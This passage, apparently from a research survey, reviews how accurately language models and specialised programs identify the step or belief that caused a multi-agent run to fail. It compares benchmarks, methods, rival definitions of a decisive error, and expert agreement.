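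DCFA then uses a language model to simulate correcting steps. The model rewrites the run up to a certain step, predicts how it would have ended, and compares the prediction with the correct answer. This follows the logic of the counterfactual test without rerunning the agent. The simulation added about 2 points of accuracy on short runs and 3 on long ones, but raised the time per run from about 32 seconds to 300. It also requires the correct answer, which an agent diagnosing itself seldom has.

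BLADE doesn't need the correct answer to diagnose a failure. It estimates which earlier steps each step depends on, then audits how the step used them. In one run, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. A dependency graph alone would connect these steps without showing where the error entered.

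Guo and colleagues' experiments support this. Adding the graph alone helped only sometimes, but adding the audits raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points on all four sets of runs they examined. This fits the classical theory, in which a justification structure yields a conflict set only after a prediction fails.

Runtime verification comes closest to Reiter's theory. Hipler and colleagues write the system description in Lola, a language for monitoring streams of data. At each moment, their program can list every minimal diagnosis and work out when each fault may have occurred. For example, the explanation might be that one component was faulty a moment ago and another is faulty now. Diagnosing beliefs requires this timing information because beliefs can go out of date.

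The tests covered circuits with 6 and 14 components. On the smaller circuit, working out when faults began took up to 8.7 seconds per moment when the program looked back over the last 5 moments, and up to 136 seconds when it looked back over the last 12. In the larger circuit, where past values affect later ones, the program was sure to find a fault only if the fault had begun within the period it reviewed. An agent's false belief can cause a failure dozens of steps after the agent adopts it, so that period would have to be long. Developers could write such a description for an agent's tools and surroundings, but nobody has one for the language model itself.

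### Memories that keep their reasons

An agent can record the dependencies between its beliefs as it goes, instead of reconstructing them after a failure. In 1979, the computer scientist Jon Doyle built a truth maintenance system that does this. As Almeida and Casals describe it, the system marks each belief as accepted or not and stores the combinations of beliefs that support it. When a belief loses its support, the system withdraws it.

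*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without such a record. In one simulated history, an assistant verifies a software library and remembers that it passed. The library uses an AI model that relies on a digital signing key. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the key has been revoked. Six sessions after that, the user asks the assistant to publish the library, and it does. The assistant's memory was accurate when written, and the user did not mention the library when reporting that the key had been revoked.

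One remedy, Tether, adds a field to each stored verdict that lists the exact items it depends on. Before the agent reads its memory, a program checks those items and changes "passed" to "not established" if any of them has failed or has a newer version. Tether does not mark the library as failed, because it may still be fine. *AGM* theorists call this contraction, which *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) defines as removing a belief without asserting its negation.

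With a memory of plain facts, the agent published 62% of the items whose problem lay further up the chain, compared with 0.3% with Tether. The agent using Tether also made 37% fewer checks than one that verified everything. Letting the agent see its entire memory of plain facts only reduced the rate to 25%. Tether's benefit depends on recording what relies on what, however. Its failure rate rose to between 9.4% and 22.1% when users explained those links in a different session from the verification.

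Tether works forwards from a known failure to the beliefs it undermines, while diagnosis works backwards from a failure to the beliefs that caused it. The same links could serve both purposes. If the library fails its check, the result is a conflict set consisting of the assumptions that the library, the model and the key are each sound. But the experiments measured safe publishing and the number of checks, not whether the agent could name the item at fault.

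When nobody states the links, a language model has to infer them. *PACMI* (2026), which describes itself as a truth maintenance system for memories in ordinary language, works this way. *TRACE* (2026) treats suggested invalidations more cautiously, as hypotheses, and uses a second stage to check whether the old statement is incompatible with the new evidence. For example, a later chat about train travel does not cancel an itinerary, but a change of destination can invalidate a recommendation made for the old destination. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) proves that its verifier accepts a claim in a conversation only if everything in the claim's recorded chain of support still stands, but it does not prove that the record is accurate.

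### Which parts of the theory carry over?

The logic of conflict sets applies to beliefs as well as to multipliers. Choosing tests carefully also helps, even without reliable priors. By auditing only the most likely dependencies, BLADE examined 13% to 23% as many pairs of steps as an exhaustive audit, and was at least as accurate on three of four sets of runs. But the tests also need to be checked. Before *ProbeAgent* (2026) interprets a failure, it confirms that a reference solution passes the test and that doing nothing fails. After explaining the error, it checks whether the same error recurs in new tasks.

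Diagnostic tools for language-model agents can also abstain, although few of these tools do. Zhu and Chang's program gives no verdict on components for which it has little data, and the AgentRx judge can return "inconclusive", but AgentScope, DCFA and BLADE always name a step.

An agent cannot expect to have a complete model, but missing inferences never make GDE eliminate a candidate by mistake. False inferences do more damage because they can eliminate the correct diagnosis. Suppose that leg A is slow and the courier's other beliefs are true, but a language model wrongly reports that leg C does not take 6 minutes. This adds the conflict set {c}, and the diagnoses become {a, c}, {b, c} and {c, k1}. All of them include c, even though c is true, and the correct diagnosis {a} is no longer among them.

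The courier can protect itself by adding a belief, v, that the language model's judgment was correct. The new conflict set is then {c, v}, and there are six diagnoses. One of them, {a, v}, is right, because leg A is slow and the language model made a mistake. AgentRx and BLADE do something similar informally by letting the final judge overrule the earlier findings.

This protection has a drawback when one language model makes every check, because v then belongs to every conflict set and {v} alone explains all the reported violations. To rule out that explanation, the agent needs evidence that does not depend on the same model's judgement. The T-shirt recount comes close to providing this, because the model only writes the rule and ordinary code applies it.

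## How accurately do language models find the step that caused a failure?

Most research on diagnosing language-model agents is about finding a mistaken step rather than a false belief. Researchers give a language model the transcript of a failed run and ask which step caused the failure, a task called failure attribution. In 2025, models were often no better than random guessing. By late 2026, the highest accuracy was just over 50% on short runs and just under 40% on long ones.

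The usual test is Zhang and colleagues' Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs in which teams of agents tried to answer real-world questions. In 126 of the runs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled the team, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 are by Magentic-One, a hand-designed team, and have between 5 and 130 steps. Three experts divided up the transcripts and labelled the agent and the step responsible for each failure. If several mistakes in a run were decisive, they labelled the earliest. They discussed uncertain cases and checked one another's labels. The whole process took 84 hours of work.

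A model can name the right agent and still get the step wrong, because an agent may act many times in one run. A developer may need only the agent's name to know whose instructions to check. But an agent examining its own run already knows who acted, so it needs to identify the step.

Who&When also differs from self-diagnosis because the model reads a transcript of a run it did not take part in. The agents in the short runs all used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A 2026 model reading these runs is looking for a much weaker model's mistakes, and its own mistakes may be harder for it to recognize.

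### The first results

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read the transcripts in three ways. It read the whole transcript at once, went through it step by step and stopped at the first mistake it found, or repeatedly chose which half contained the mistake. The table shows how often GPT-4o was right when it was not given the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Right agent, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs |
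|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Halving | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

On the short runs, all three methods were worse than a random guess at finding the step. Reading everything at once worked best for finding the agent, probably because the model could compare what all the agents had done. Reading step by step was better for finding the step in long runs. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because language models struggle to pick out one detail from a long text. But a model that stops at the first apparent mistake misses any correction the team made later.

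Giving the model the correct answer to the question raised its step-by-step score on short runs from 15.3% to 25.5%, but did not help on long ones. Models trained to reason at length also scored low on the long runs, with OpenAI's o1 at 13.8% and DeepSeek R1 at 6.9%. In the longest transcripts, with more than 90 steps, GPT-4o's accuracy was close to zero whichever way it read them.

Narrowing the search to one agent helped a little. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read each long transcript all at once to pick the agent responsible, then go step by step through only that agent's actions. This raised step accuracy to 12.3%, but used nearly nine times as much text as reading the transcript once.

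### Newer models

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer commercial models on the same question. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 named the right step in 50.8% of the short runs and 35.7% of the long ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 52.4% and 35.7%. The older Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on long runs, 39.3%, and scored 46.0% on short ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.8% and 25.0%, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 42.9% and 28.6%. The highest scores among seven small open models were 22.2% on short runs and 10.7% on long ones.

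Models are still much better at identifying the agent that caused a failure than the step. On the long runs, Opus 5 named the right agent 82.1% of the time, more than twice as often as it named the right step.

These differences between models may be due to chance, because the percentages come from only 63 short runs and 28 long ones. Opus 4.8 found the correct step in just one more long run than Opus 5. A score of 35.7% on the long runs is compatible with a true accuracy from about 21% to 54%. Who&When has also been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on some of its labels.

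Stronger models than these now exist, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. *Fine-MFA* (2026) tests one later model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it uses 270 failed runs by agents that work with images, so its scores cannot be compared with those on Who&When.

### Separating causes from consequences

A mistake often leads to later steps that look worse than the mistake itself. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this downstream contamination. In one Who&When run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page, and went wrong again while trying to recover. A reader looking for the most obvious error will blame the failed recovery attempts and overlook the click.

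One approach is to train a model on labelled failures. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, produced labels by running the counterfactual test automatically. A program given the correct answer starts at the beginning of a failed run, makes a small correction to one step, and reruns the agents from there. If they still fail, it tries the next step. It labels the first step whose correction leads to success as the decisive error. The researchers also corrupted one step in successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on the more than 2,000 labelled runs from both methods.

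AgenTracer's search stops at the first successful rerun, so if that rerun succeeded by luck, the search would label too early a step as the cause. Diagnostic feedback from the trained model still improved the performance of existing agent teams by 4.8% to 14.2%.

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, instead follow how an error spreads. Their program, EMFA, uses GPT-4o without training it. Like DCFA and BLADE, it reconstructs which steps relied on which. It then works as follows:

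1. It finds the step where the failure becomes visible, such as a wrong final answer.
2. It works backwards from there to collect the steps whose information contributed to the failure.
3. It goes forwards through those steps, marking where errors enter, spread or get corrected.
4. It looks separately for loops, in which agents keep trying to do the same thing without making progress.
5. It picks at most four candidate steps and asks, for each, whether repairing it would have prevented the failure.

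EMFA's repairs are hypothetical, and it does not rerun the agents. Both kinds of search contribute to its accuracy. Without the search for spreading errors, it found the right step in 13.5% of short runs and 1.7% of long ones. Without the search for loops, the figures were 33.3% and 31.0%, so that search helped mainly on the short runs.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' method, SOAP, learns from failed runs without being told which step was wrong. It passes each step through an open model and records the model's internal representation of it, which is a long list of numbers. Even in a failed run, most steps are ordinary. A collection of failed runs therefore shows in which directions the representations of ordinary steps usually vary. SOAP selects some of these directions and calculates q(t), the average squared projection of step t onto them. A low value means that the step does not fit the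 usual pattern. The step's first score is

S(t) = 1 / (q(t) + ε),

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. To deal with downstream contamination, SOAP then gives each step i some credit for the trouble that follows from it:

S̃(i) = S(i) + γB(i).

Here B(i) is a weighted average of the later steps' scores, with more weight on steps that draw heavily on step i. This reliance is measured by the model's attention, the mechanism by which it uses earlier text when processing later text. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much B(i) adds to step i's score. Suppose the wrong click scores 2 and the last recovery attempt, which depends on it, scores 3. With γ = 0.6, the click's score rises to 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8, while the last attempt stays at 3 because no step follows it. SOAP therefore now identifies the click as the cause of the failure.

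This correction raised SOAP's accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on short runs, but only from 33.3% to 34.5% on long runs. SOAP still depends on some labels, because the researchers used a labelled fifth of the runs to choose settings such as γ. It relies on internal signals rather than asking the model which step was wrong. Zheng and colleagues also found internal signals more informative than the answers of small models.

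The table compares step accuracy on Who&When for these methods and for two newer models that simply answered the question.

| Method | Model that reads the run | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer | Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Direct question | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Direct question | Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |

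The rows are only roughly comparable because Liao and colleagues tested EMFA on all 184 runs, while Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues each used about half. Small leads may also be due to chance. EMFA beat the previous best method on long runs by 3.45 percentage points, which is two runs out of 58.

The methods clearly help weaker models, since EMFA more than tripled GPT-4o's accuracy on short runs. By late 2026, though, newer models did about as well without these methods. How much the methods would add to a strong model is less clear. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that filtering out unlikely steps beforehand raised GPT-5's step accuracy by 13.6 points. But when Liao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with three newer open models, EMFA's accuracy on short runs fell to about 40%.

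### Errors that researchers planted

Models have scored much higher than this on tests with planted errors, which researchers often use because labelling natural failures is slow. *ReCast* (2026) describes the largest such test set, Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 failed runs. Its makers inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept the runs that then failed, so they know where each error is.

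*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the planted step in 90.9% of the collection's 6,257 text runs. Its program counts words, short phrases and fragments of words in each step, and learns from labelled runs which of them distinguish the mistaken step from the others in the same run. It does not use a language model. After selecting a step, it passes only that step to a second program, which classifies the error. Together, the two programs identified the agent, step and error type all correctly in 77.5% of runs, compared with 69.3% when the second program read the whole transcript.

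RecordRoute is far less accurate on natural failures, even when Duan and colleagues train it on labels from the same collection. It found the right step in 37.5% of the short Who&When runs and in 27.1% of the runs in TraceElephant, another collection of natural failures. On planted errors in agent systems it had not seen in training, it was right in 49.0% of runs, slightly below the 49.4% it would have scored by always blaming the last step.

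*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends checking every score against such rules, which choose a step by its position without reading the run. The useful figure is the difference,

L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best position rule.

On the short Who&When runs, always blaming the first step is right 15.9% of the time, so RecordRoute's L is 21.6 points. On TraceElephant, always blaming the middle step is right 8.7% of the time, so its L is 18.3 points. RecordRoute therefore learns something about natural failures, but much less than one would expect from the 90.9% figure.

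Planted errors are easy to find partly because of their wording. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined runs in which an agent called ALFAgent plays a text game. In one, the agent declares that a book is ready to be placed, although an earlier step shows that the book was not there. To diagnose this properly, a reader has to compare the two steps. Yet a simple word-counting program that looked at each step in isolation found the planted error in all 311 runs. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's o3 found it in only 56% to 59%. Xu and Gao's tests cannot establish whether the text states the mistake plainly or carries traces of how the researchers inserted it.

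Models trained on planted errors can learn to rely on cues left by the planting instead of recognizing the error itself. In all but one of the ALFAgent runs, the agent's written reasoning stops right after the planted error. Xu and Gao trained two small models on these runs, and both became almost perfect at finding the error. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps, without moving the error, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, without this training, lost 4 and 9 points. AgenTracer was also trained partly on planted errors, which is a reason for caution, but its score on Who&When comes from natural failures, where such cues would not help it.

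Xu and Gao found the opposite pattern on natural failures in a third collection, AFTraj. GPT-4.1 found 54.5% of the natural errors, and the word counter found only 20.0%. On planted errors, the word counter did better, finding 65.7% to GPT-4.1's 48.1%. Some of this difference may come from the tasks, since all of AFTraj's coding failures were planted. The two methods tied at 50.3% overall because the collection has about two planted errors for every natural one.

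### What the transcript leaves out

Who&When records what each agent wrote, but not all of its inputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judge that in at least 21% of Who&When's runs, a developer could not reliably identify the responsible step from the agents' outputs alone. They therefore built TraceElephant, a set of 220 natural failures from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and the programming agent SWE-Agent. Each record includes the full input to every step, such as instructions, earlier messages and tool results, along with details of the system's setup.

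They then removed parts of the record to see what difference it made. The table shows step accuracy for a model that reads the whole record at once and for a program that looks up parts of it as needed. Both had the correct answer to the task.

| What the reader sees | Reading at once | Looking things up |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 28% | 30% |
| No details of the system | 21% | 23% |
| No inputs | 18% | 19% |
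| Outputs only | 16% | 17% |

Giving models the full record nearly doubled their accuracy, and the inputs helped most. Some of the low scores on Who&When may therefore reflect missing evidence rather than poor reasoning. A later model that reads only the outputs would lack the same evidence, however capable it is.

TraceElephant also lets a program rerun the agents. Chen and colleagues' best method proposes candidate steps, then reruns the system from each one with something changed to see what would have happened. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. When the correct answer was unknown, the gain was smaller, from 26.1% to 27.6%.

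Mistakes early in a run were especially hard to find. In the Magentic-One runs, accuracy was 8% when the decisive step fell in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that early errors, such as a wrong initial assumption, may have no visible effect until much later.

Inputs help trace beliefs as well as steps, because they can show whether an agent received false information from a teammate or tool, or drew a false conclusion from correct information. In the first case the agent should trust that source less, and in the second it should change how it reasons.

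But none of these tests requires the model to identify the belief that caused the failure. If the courier's late delivery were a run in Who&When, the label might be the step at which the courier promised to arrive within 13 minutes. A model that picked this step would get full marks without knowing whether leg A is slow or route 1 has a detour. Who&When Pro also requires the model to choose from 18 types of error, covering areas such as perception, planning and verification. That would narrow the search, but "planning error" fits both explanations of the courier's mistake.

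The scoring also doesn't reward a model for reporting uncertainty. Accuracy counts one answer per run, so a model gains nothing by answering "step 4 or step 7", even if the evidence favours neither. Duan and colleagues did measure how often the right step was among RecordRoute's first three choices. On the short Who&When runs, it was there 77.8% of the time, about twice as often as it came first. This figure is high partly because the runs are short, since ranking the steps by how many words they share with the task puts the right one in the top three 65.9% of the time.

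## Does a failed run have one decisive mistake?

A failed run does not always have one decisive mistake, although scoring a model on one step per run assumes that it does. Some failures have two causes, either of which would have been enough. Researchers also disagree about what makes a mistake decisive, and experts reading the same run often mark different steps.

### Rival definitions

Suppose a team of agents has to report a company's profit margin for 2024. At step 3, a search agent opens the table for 2023. At step 5, an agent responsible for confirming sources approves it. The calculation is sound, but at step 8 a writing agent submits the wrong margin.

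Zhang and colleagues would look for the earliest step whose correction turns the failure into a success. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CORRECT*, write this as a formula. Let R(τ) be 1 if the run τ succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let τ[k] be the run with step k corrected. The decisive errors of a failed run are

D(τ) = {k : R(τ) = 0 and R(τ[k]) = 1},

and the label is the smallest k in this set. Here D is {3, 5}, because a careful check would also have saved the run, so the label is step 3.

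Chen and colleagues instead label the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. They treat a mistake as recoverable while another agent still has the job of catching it, so they would blame the checking agent at step 5. Under their stricter formal definition, failure is inevitable only when every feasible continuation fails. The writing agent could still have noticed the year, so the definition, taken literally, would put the label at step 8. Annotators therefore have to judge which recoveries were reasonable to expect.

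*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* labels every contributing error that no agent later corrected. It does not require that correcting one step would rescue the run, partly because several errors often combine to cause a failure. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) picks only the first contributing error.

Shah looks for the latest step at which redoing the agent's decision still rescues the run. The rule uses the latest step because agents can act differently each time they are run. Rerunning a team from a harmless early step also redoes every later step. If one of those later steps goes better and the run succeeds, the harmless step appears to matter.

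| Definition | Used by | Step in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest step whose correction rescues the run | Zhang and colleagues; Yu and colleagues | 3 |
| Earliest step at which failure is inevitable | Chen and colleagues | 5, or 8 if taken literally |
| All uncorrected errors that contributed | *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* | 3 and 5 |
| First error that contributed | *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* | 3 |
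| Latest step at which deciding again helps | Shah | 5, or 8 if the writing agent often notices the year |

Researchers describe the Who&When labels in different ways. Zhang and colleagues defined them by the effect of a correction. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the earliest errors from which the system cannot recover, and *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* describes them as the first contributing errors. A model that follows one description may be marked wrong against labels based on another.

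### Two mistakes in one run

Now suppose a single agent does the whole task and makes two unrelated mistakes. At step 3 it opens the 2023 table instead of the 2024 one, and at step 7 it divides profit by costs instead of revenue. Revenue was 100 in both years, while profit was 20 in 2024 and 24 in 2023. The table below shows the margin the agent would calculate with neither mistake, either one, or both.

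| | Right formula | Wrong formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 table | 20% | 25% |
| 2023 table | 24% | 32% |

The agent reports 32% when the correct answer is 20%. Correcting only step 3 gives 25%, and correcting only step 7 gives 24%. Neither correction alone produces the right answer, so D is empty and the run has no decisive error. The agent gets 20% only if both steps are corrected, so the pair resembles a minimal diagnosis with two members.

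If the question had been whether the margin was above 30%, the agent would have wrongly answered yes. Correcting either mistake would bring the figure below 30%, so both steps are decisive, and step 3 is labeled the decisive error only because it came first. *HPFA* (2026) uses the same convention for chains of reasoning and treats later repairable steps as consequences of the first. Here the later mistake is not a consequence of the first, because the agent's formula didn't depend on which table it opened. The agent makes the same two mistakes under either question, so whether a run has a decisive error can depend on the question.

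The answer can also depend on whether one counts steps or beliefs. Suppose an agent must report the margins of two companies and uses the same wrong formula for both. Correcting either step leaves the other margin wrong, so no single step is decisive. But both steps rest on one false belief about the formula, and correcting that belief would repair the run. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) partly allows for this by grouping errors that conflict with the same instruction or fact.

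All these verdicts depend on the other steps staying the same. In a real rerun, an agent that opens the right table may also happen to choose the right formula, so a method that reruns the agent, such as *HPFA*, could attribute the failure to step 3 alone.

Qi and colleagues call an error decisive if the run would succeed once that step is corrected and the rest is allowed to "unfold correctly". Taken literally, this definition makes the first mistake in every run decisive, even a harmless one, because a run with no mistakes from that point on will succeed. Their annotators avoid this problem by setting aside mistakes that the agent later repaired. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, add that changing one step also changes later prompts and tool results, so reruns may not consistently point to the same step. Their program uses a language model to simulate the correction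 instead of rerunning the task.

### What theories of causation add

The wrong margin is overdetermined, like the lock that stayed shut because the agent was wrong about both the key and the direction. The simple counterfactual test identifies neither mistake as a cause, because correcting only one would not have prevented the failure.

Theories of actual causation are designed to avoid this result. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes one that defines a cause as a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The wrong table and the wrong formula are each sufficient for a wrong margin, so both are causes. In the question about 30%, they are sufficient only together, and again both are causes.

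The same work gets a different answer from a definition by Joseph Halpern, which tests a change while holding chosen other facts as they actually were. Correcting only the table or only the formula still leaves the margin wrong, so under this definition the cause is both mistakes together, and each is only part of it. This answer is more useful to someone repairing the agent because it shows that both mistakes need fixing.

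These theories also cover preemption, in which one potential cause acts before another can. In an example from *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026), Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's arrives. Suzy's throw is the cause, although Billy's would have broken the bottle anyway. Similarly, an agent might open the wrong table, ignore it, and copy a wrong margin from a forum. Copying the margin caused the failure, but if a developer fixes only that, the agent may use the wrong table next time. The developer therefore has reason to look for more than the actual cause.

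Shah shares out the blame with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. In a simplified version, let v(S) be the chance of failure if the mistakes in S remain and all others are corrected. With two mistakes, the share of step 3 is the average of what it adds by itself and what it adds when step 7 is already wrong:

φ₃ = ½[v({3}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({3, 7}) − v({7})].

For the wrong margin, this is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½. For the question about 30%, it is ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½. Each mistake gets half the blame in both cases, although fixing the first case takes two corrections and fixing the second takes one. Shah's own version draws new actions for the other steps instead of correcting them. In a simulated run that failed only if two steps both went wrong, that version assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to those steps and almost nothing to a third.

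### How many mistakes do failed runs contain?

Qi and colleagues had annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs from two existing collections. The annotators found 381 errors, more than seven per run. Each run already had one error labelled as critical. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 62%, while 31% persisted until the end. The remaining 7% were never repaired but did no harm, such as a miscount of search results that no later decision relied on. The average run therefore had about two persistent errors besides the critical one. Some of these may have been consequences of the critical error, so the count does not measure how often failures have several independent causes.

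*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tried to repair 1,299 failed runs by replacing one step at a time. It found a successful replacement in 43% of them, ranging from 22% on hard web questions to 52% on school mathematics. In most of the repaired runs, only one or two steps had a successful replacement. The other 57% of runs may still have had a decisive error, because *CausalFlow* tried only three replacements per step. Outside the coding tasks, it predicted the outcome of each replacement instead of running it, so some of the repairs may not work.

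### Do experts agree on the mistake?

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that a failure often has several reasonable explanations. Its dataset, MP-Bench, contains 289 runs from Magentic-One and CaptainAgent, the systems also used for Who&When. Three experts independently judged every step of every run. For each step they marked as a failure, they gave a reason and described what the agent should have done. The annotation took about 346 hours.

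The experts often disagreed. Of the steps that at least one of them marked, only 16% were marked by all three, 28% by two, and 56% by just one. Disagreement between pairs of experts reached about 60%. In one example, an analyst faults the agents for writing code instead of searching the web first, while another finds the code acceptable.

However, the experts' instructions were to mark every incorrect action, including repeated ones, rather than the action that decided the outcome. Two experts could agree on what made a run fail and still disagree about whether a clumsy search was a mistake. The 60% figure therefore does not measure disagreement about the decisive error, though other collections come closer to measuring it.

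| Runs | What annotators looked for | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MP-Bench | Every incorrect action | All three agreed on 16% of marked steps |
| TraceElephant, by Chen and colleagues | Step at which failure became inevitable, and the agent responsible | Alpha of 0.64 for steps and 0.72 for agents |
| Customer service, by Qi and colleagues | Earliest mistake responsible for the failure | Kappa of 0.91 |
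| Long coding tasks, by Qi and colleagues | Earliest mistake responsible for the failure | Kappa of 0.67 |

Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa are both 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. The TraceElephant figures come from the first round, before the annotators discussed uncertain cases. If alpha counts all disagreements equally, 0.64 means that annotators chose different steps in about a third of comparisons. Their final labels are unanimous, so testing a model on them does not distinguish doubtful cases from clear ones.

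Agreement varies with the task. In customer service, the request and the rules probably make it fairly clear what the agent should have done. The coding runs average 120 steps, and programmers can reasonably prefer different approaches. Who&When may be even less clear-cut, since Yu and colleagues report that its annotators disagreed more than half the time.

### Were the benchmarks to blame for the low scores?

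In and colleagues claim that models scored badly on Who&When because it labels only one mistake per run, not because the models are bad at finding mistakes. They asked each model three times to list every mistake in a run, then ranked the steps by how many of the three lists included them. They also ranked the steps by how many experts had marked them, and compared the two rankings.

Their measure, nDCG, gives more credit for important steps near the top of the list. In its simpler version, if gᵢ is the number of experts who marked the step that the model ranks i-th, the model's total over the first five places is

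DCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1).

Dividing by the total for the best possible ranking gives a score between 0 and 1. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Magentic-One, average 33 steps | CaptainAgent, average 8 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| o3-mini | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

The models did much better than chance, except for o3-mini on the short runs. The models in this table also scored at least 7.3 out of 10 when a language model judged how well their reasons agreed with the experts' reasons. This supports the view that single labels don't capture some of what models can find.

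But nDCG is also much more lenient. Suppose three experts marked step 3, two marked step 7 and one marked step 9, and a model ranks them 7, 3, 9. Its discounted total is 2 + 1.89 + 0.5 = 4.39 out of a possible 4.76, so it scores 0.92. On Who&When, a model that put step 7 first when the label was step 3 would score zero. The results from In and colleagues cannot show how much the single labels mattered, because the runs, the question and most of the models changed along with the scoring.

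Ambiguous labels probably lowered the early scores, but two other findings suggest that the models were also part of the problem. On the short Who&When runs, GPT-4o found the labelled step about 15% of the time. Qi and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 and early 2026 on the same labels, and the best found it 47% of the time. Some of these models may have seen the labels in training, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. In the customer-service runs, where annotators nearly always agreed, the best of the seven still found the labelled step only 52.5% of the time. On the long coding runs, none of the seven exceeded 17.4%.

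In and colleagues also suggest that repeated answers from a model reflect different reasonable perspectives. Yet most models scored about as well with randomness turned off. Combining answers from three different models helped more, and scored higher than any single model. This is probably because repeated answers from one model tend to miss the same mistakes, some of which other models can identify.

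### Programs that return several steps

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* describes OAT, a program that learns only from successful runs. OAT takes a language model's internal representation of each step, learns how these representations normally change during a run, and flags steps that depart from the pattern. The researchers tested it on 88 failed runs, averaging about seven steps, in which one agent used tools. They had labelled all the contributing errors in these runs.

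| Method | Share of flagged steps that were errors | Share of errors flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One random step | 28% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 18% |
| Isolation Forest, a standard anomaly detector | 31% | 69% |
| OAT, three most unusual steps | 32% | 71% |
| OAT, all steps above a threshold | 44% | 48% |

GPT-5 did worse than a random guess. OAT did better, but picking three of the seven steps at random would include about 40% of the errors, and the much simpler Isolation Forest nearly matched OAT's three-step version. On Who&When, OAT's three steps included the labelled step in 45% of runs, compared with 28% for GPT-5's lists. The researchers acknowledge that an unusual step may not be a cause and that a harmful step may look normal.

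Feng and colleagues use conformal prediction, which makes a set large enough to contain the right answer at a chosen rate. Their program gives each step a score for how likely it is to be the decisive error. It then uses labelled runs to find a cut-off such that, for new runs of the same kind,

P(labelled step is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 0.2, the set contains the labelled step in at least 80% of runs on average. To do this on Who&When, the paper's best method had to keep 69% of the average run, which narrows the search very little. On mathematics runs with planted errors, one version could discard up to 82% of the run by using a model trained to score the steps, but Who&When has too few labelled runs to train such a model.

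The guarantee also covers only the labelled step. If two mistakes both need fixing but only one is labelled, the set can leave out the other. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a single decisive error because more detailed labels are scarce.

### What an honest answer looks like

An honest answer is a ranked set of possible causes with reasons, and it should explain how they combine. For the wrong margin, it might read:

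- **Step 3:** The agent used the 2023 table. The heading shows the year.
- **Step 7:** The agent divided profit by costs. A profit margin divides it by revenue.
- **Repair:** Correct both. Correcting only step 3 gives 25%, and correcting only step 7 gives 24%.

A bare list of steps 3 and 7 could mean that both steps need correcting, that correcting either would be enough, or that only one is wrong and the evidence doesn't show which. In the last case, the agent needs more evidence before it changes its beliefs.

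The ranking should reflect the strength of that evidence, and votes among a model's own answers are a poor substitute for it. Testing each suspected cause gives better evidence. *DoVer* (2025) does this by changing the instructions that a coordinating agent gives its team and then rerunning the task. It confirms or rules out most of the suspected causes it tests.

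## Can agents find and test the false belief behind their own failure?

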